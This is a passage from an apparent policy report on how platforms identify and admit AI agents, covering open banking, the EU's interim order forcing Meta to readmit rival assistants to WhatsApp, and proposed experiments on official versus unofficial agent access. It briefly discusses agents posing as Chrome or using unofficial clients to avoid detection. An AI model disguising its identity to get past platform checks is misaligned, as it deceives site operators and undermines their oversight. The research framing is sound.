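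The results have been mixed. In its 2023 review, the European Commission found continuing problems with the quality of banks' interfaces, and it proposed giving customers a dashboard to see and withdraw each provider's access. Britain kept the EU's rules after leaving, and its competition authority had also ordered the nine largest banks to build a common interface. Britain had about 15 million open-banking users by July 2025, so an official route can become popular, but this figure doesn't measure how many providers stopped using the old one.

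| Arrangement | What the platform learns | Who can find the person behind a request |
|---|---|---|
| Signed web request | Which service sent it | That service, if it keeps suitable records |
| China's identity system | That a verified person or organisation is behind the agent | A legal authority that compels both agencies |
| Open banking | Which approved provider connected, and to whose account | The bank, which already knows its customer |

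Of the three, open banking leaves the smallest accountability gap because it combines identification with a right of access and rules on who pays. It would be hard to copy in full, because regulators can license companies that handle payments for others but could hardly license everyone who runs OpenClaw at home. The refund rule wouldn't help the clinic's patient, since the patient authorised the $200 payment after reading a false message.

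### Meta, rival assistants and the European order

Meta's ban on general-purpose assistants closed an existing official route to WhatsApp users. Until the ban took effect in January 2026, ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke could answer those users through the same interface that other businesses use. Meta had introduced the policy on October 15, 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026).

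The Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025 and sent Meta formal objections in February. On March 4, Meta readmitted rival assistants for a fee. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, Ribera (2026) said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain, so they remained shut out in practice. Neither the press release nor the speech gives the amount, so readers can't check this judgment.

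On June 9, the Commission ordered Meta to restore access within five working days, free of charge and on the terms that applied before the October policy. The order lasts until the investigation ends or, according to Ribera, until June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp AI rival access in 5 days* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta said it would appeal.

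The Commission rarely issues such orders before finishing an investigation. *A rare show of force* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Houthoff, lists only two others since 2001, and a court suspended one of them. Rival assistants in Europe therefore depend on a temporary order that judges could overturn.

The order applies to companies that offer assistants and gives individuals no right to put an agent in their own chats. The closest individuals have to official access is the feature that WhatsApp began testing in September. It confines each outside agent to its own chat with the user, so an agent with only that connection couldn't send 500 messages to its owner's friends. *Meta adds simplified third-party AI support to WhatsApp* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that in the same month, Meta made it easier for businesses to connect an outside AI to their official accounts without much coding.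 The dental clinic could use this, but the rules on consent and message templates would still apply.

Meta continued to exclude rivals elsewhere. *Meta Gives French AI Assistant Twin 30 Days to Leave WhatsApp* (Faisal, 2026) describes a December 4 email to Twin, a Paris company whose assistant works inside WhatsApp. Meta told Twin to stop sending ordinary replies by January 4, 2027, except in the European Economic Area, Türkiye and Brazil, where competition authorities have intervened. Twin could still send templates, but these can't carry a conversation. The account rests mainly on a photo of the email that Twin's chief executive, Hugo Mercier, posted online, and Meta has not commented. It is unclear why Meta waited more than ten months after its ban took effect to send the email.

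If the email is genuine, Meta will admit Twin in France and refuse it in most other countries. The company and its service are the same in each country, so security is a poor explanation for the difference. Twin had also identified itself by registering for the official interface, but that alone was not enough to secure access.

### Does official access draw agents away from unofficial routes?

An official route can replace an unofficial one only if it does the same job. WhatsApp's options in late 2026 fit some uses much better than others:

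| What the operator wants | Official route on WhatsApp | Reason to stay unofficial |
|---|---|---|
| To give an agent instructions by chat | The third-party agent feature | The feature is still in a small test |
| To message a business's customers | The Business Platform | Fees, customer consent and approved templates |
| To have an agent answer friends or read a family group | None | No official alternative |

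Telegram, another messaging service, offers some evidence that users go where agents are allowed. Mendes reports that Telegram embraced agents while WhatsApp users were finding that a bot could get them banned, and that Telegram became one of the main places where people give agents instructions. But WhatsApp's bans also pushed users toward Telegram, so this doesn't show how much Telegram's openness achieved by itself. It is also much easier to move a conversation with an agent to Telegram than to move a family group there.

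To tell whether official access reduces unofficial use, researchers could count how many people still use unofficial clients after an official option becomes available. Growth in official use would be weak evidence, because the new users may never have used an unofficial route. Twin's notice makes it possible to compare countries where rival assistants keep their access with countries where they lose it. The difference would probably be small, since a company that loses official access may move its users to its own app.

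WhatsApp could run a better test by offering its agent feature to randomly chosen accounts and comparing them with accounts that don't have it yet. It reportedly already detects unofficial web clients, so it could count them in both groups after three months. Suppose one account in 1,000 has such a client and the feature cuts that by a quarter. By a standard calculation, WhatsApp would need about 220,000 accounts in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. WhatsApp could easily include that many accounts, but outside researchers could not. WhatsApp would also have to check that unofficial clients hadn't just become harder to detect.

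On the open web, outside researchers could repeat Chen and colleagues' experiment with one agent that visits each site three times, once with a valid signature, once with only its name, and once posing as Chrome. If websites refused the signed visits almost as rarely as the disguised ones, honest developers would gain little by disguising their agents.
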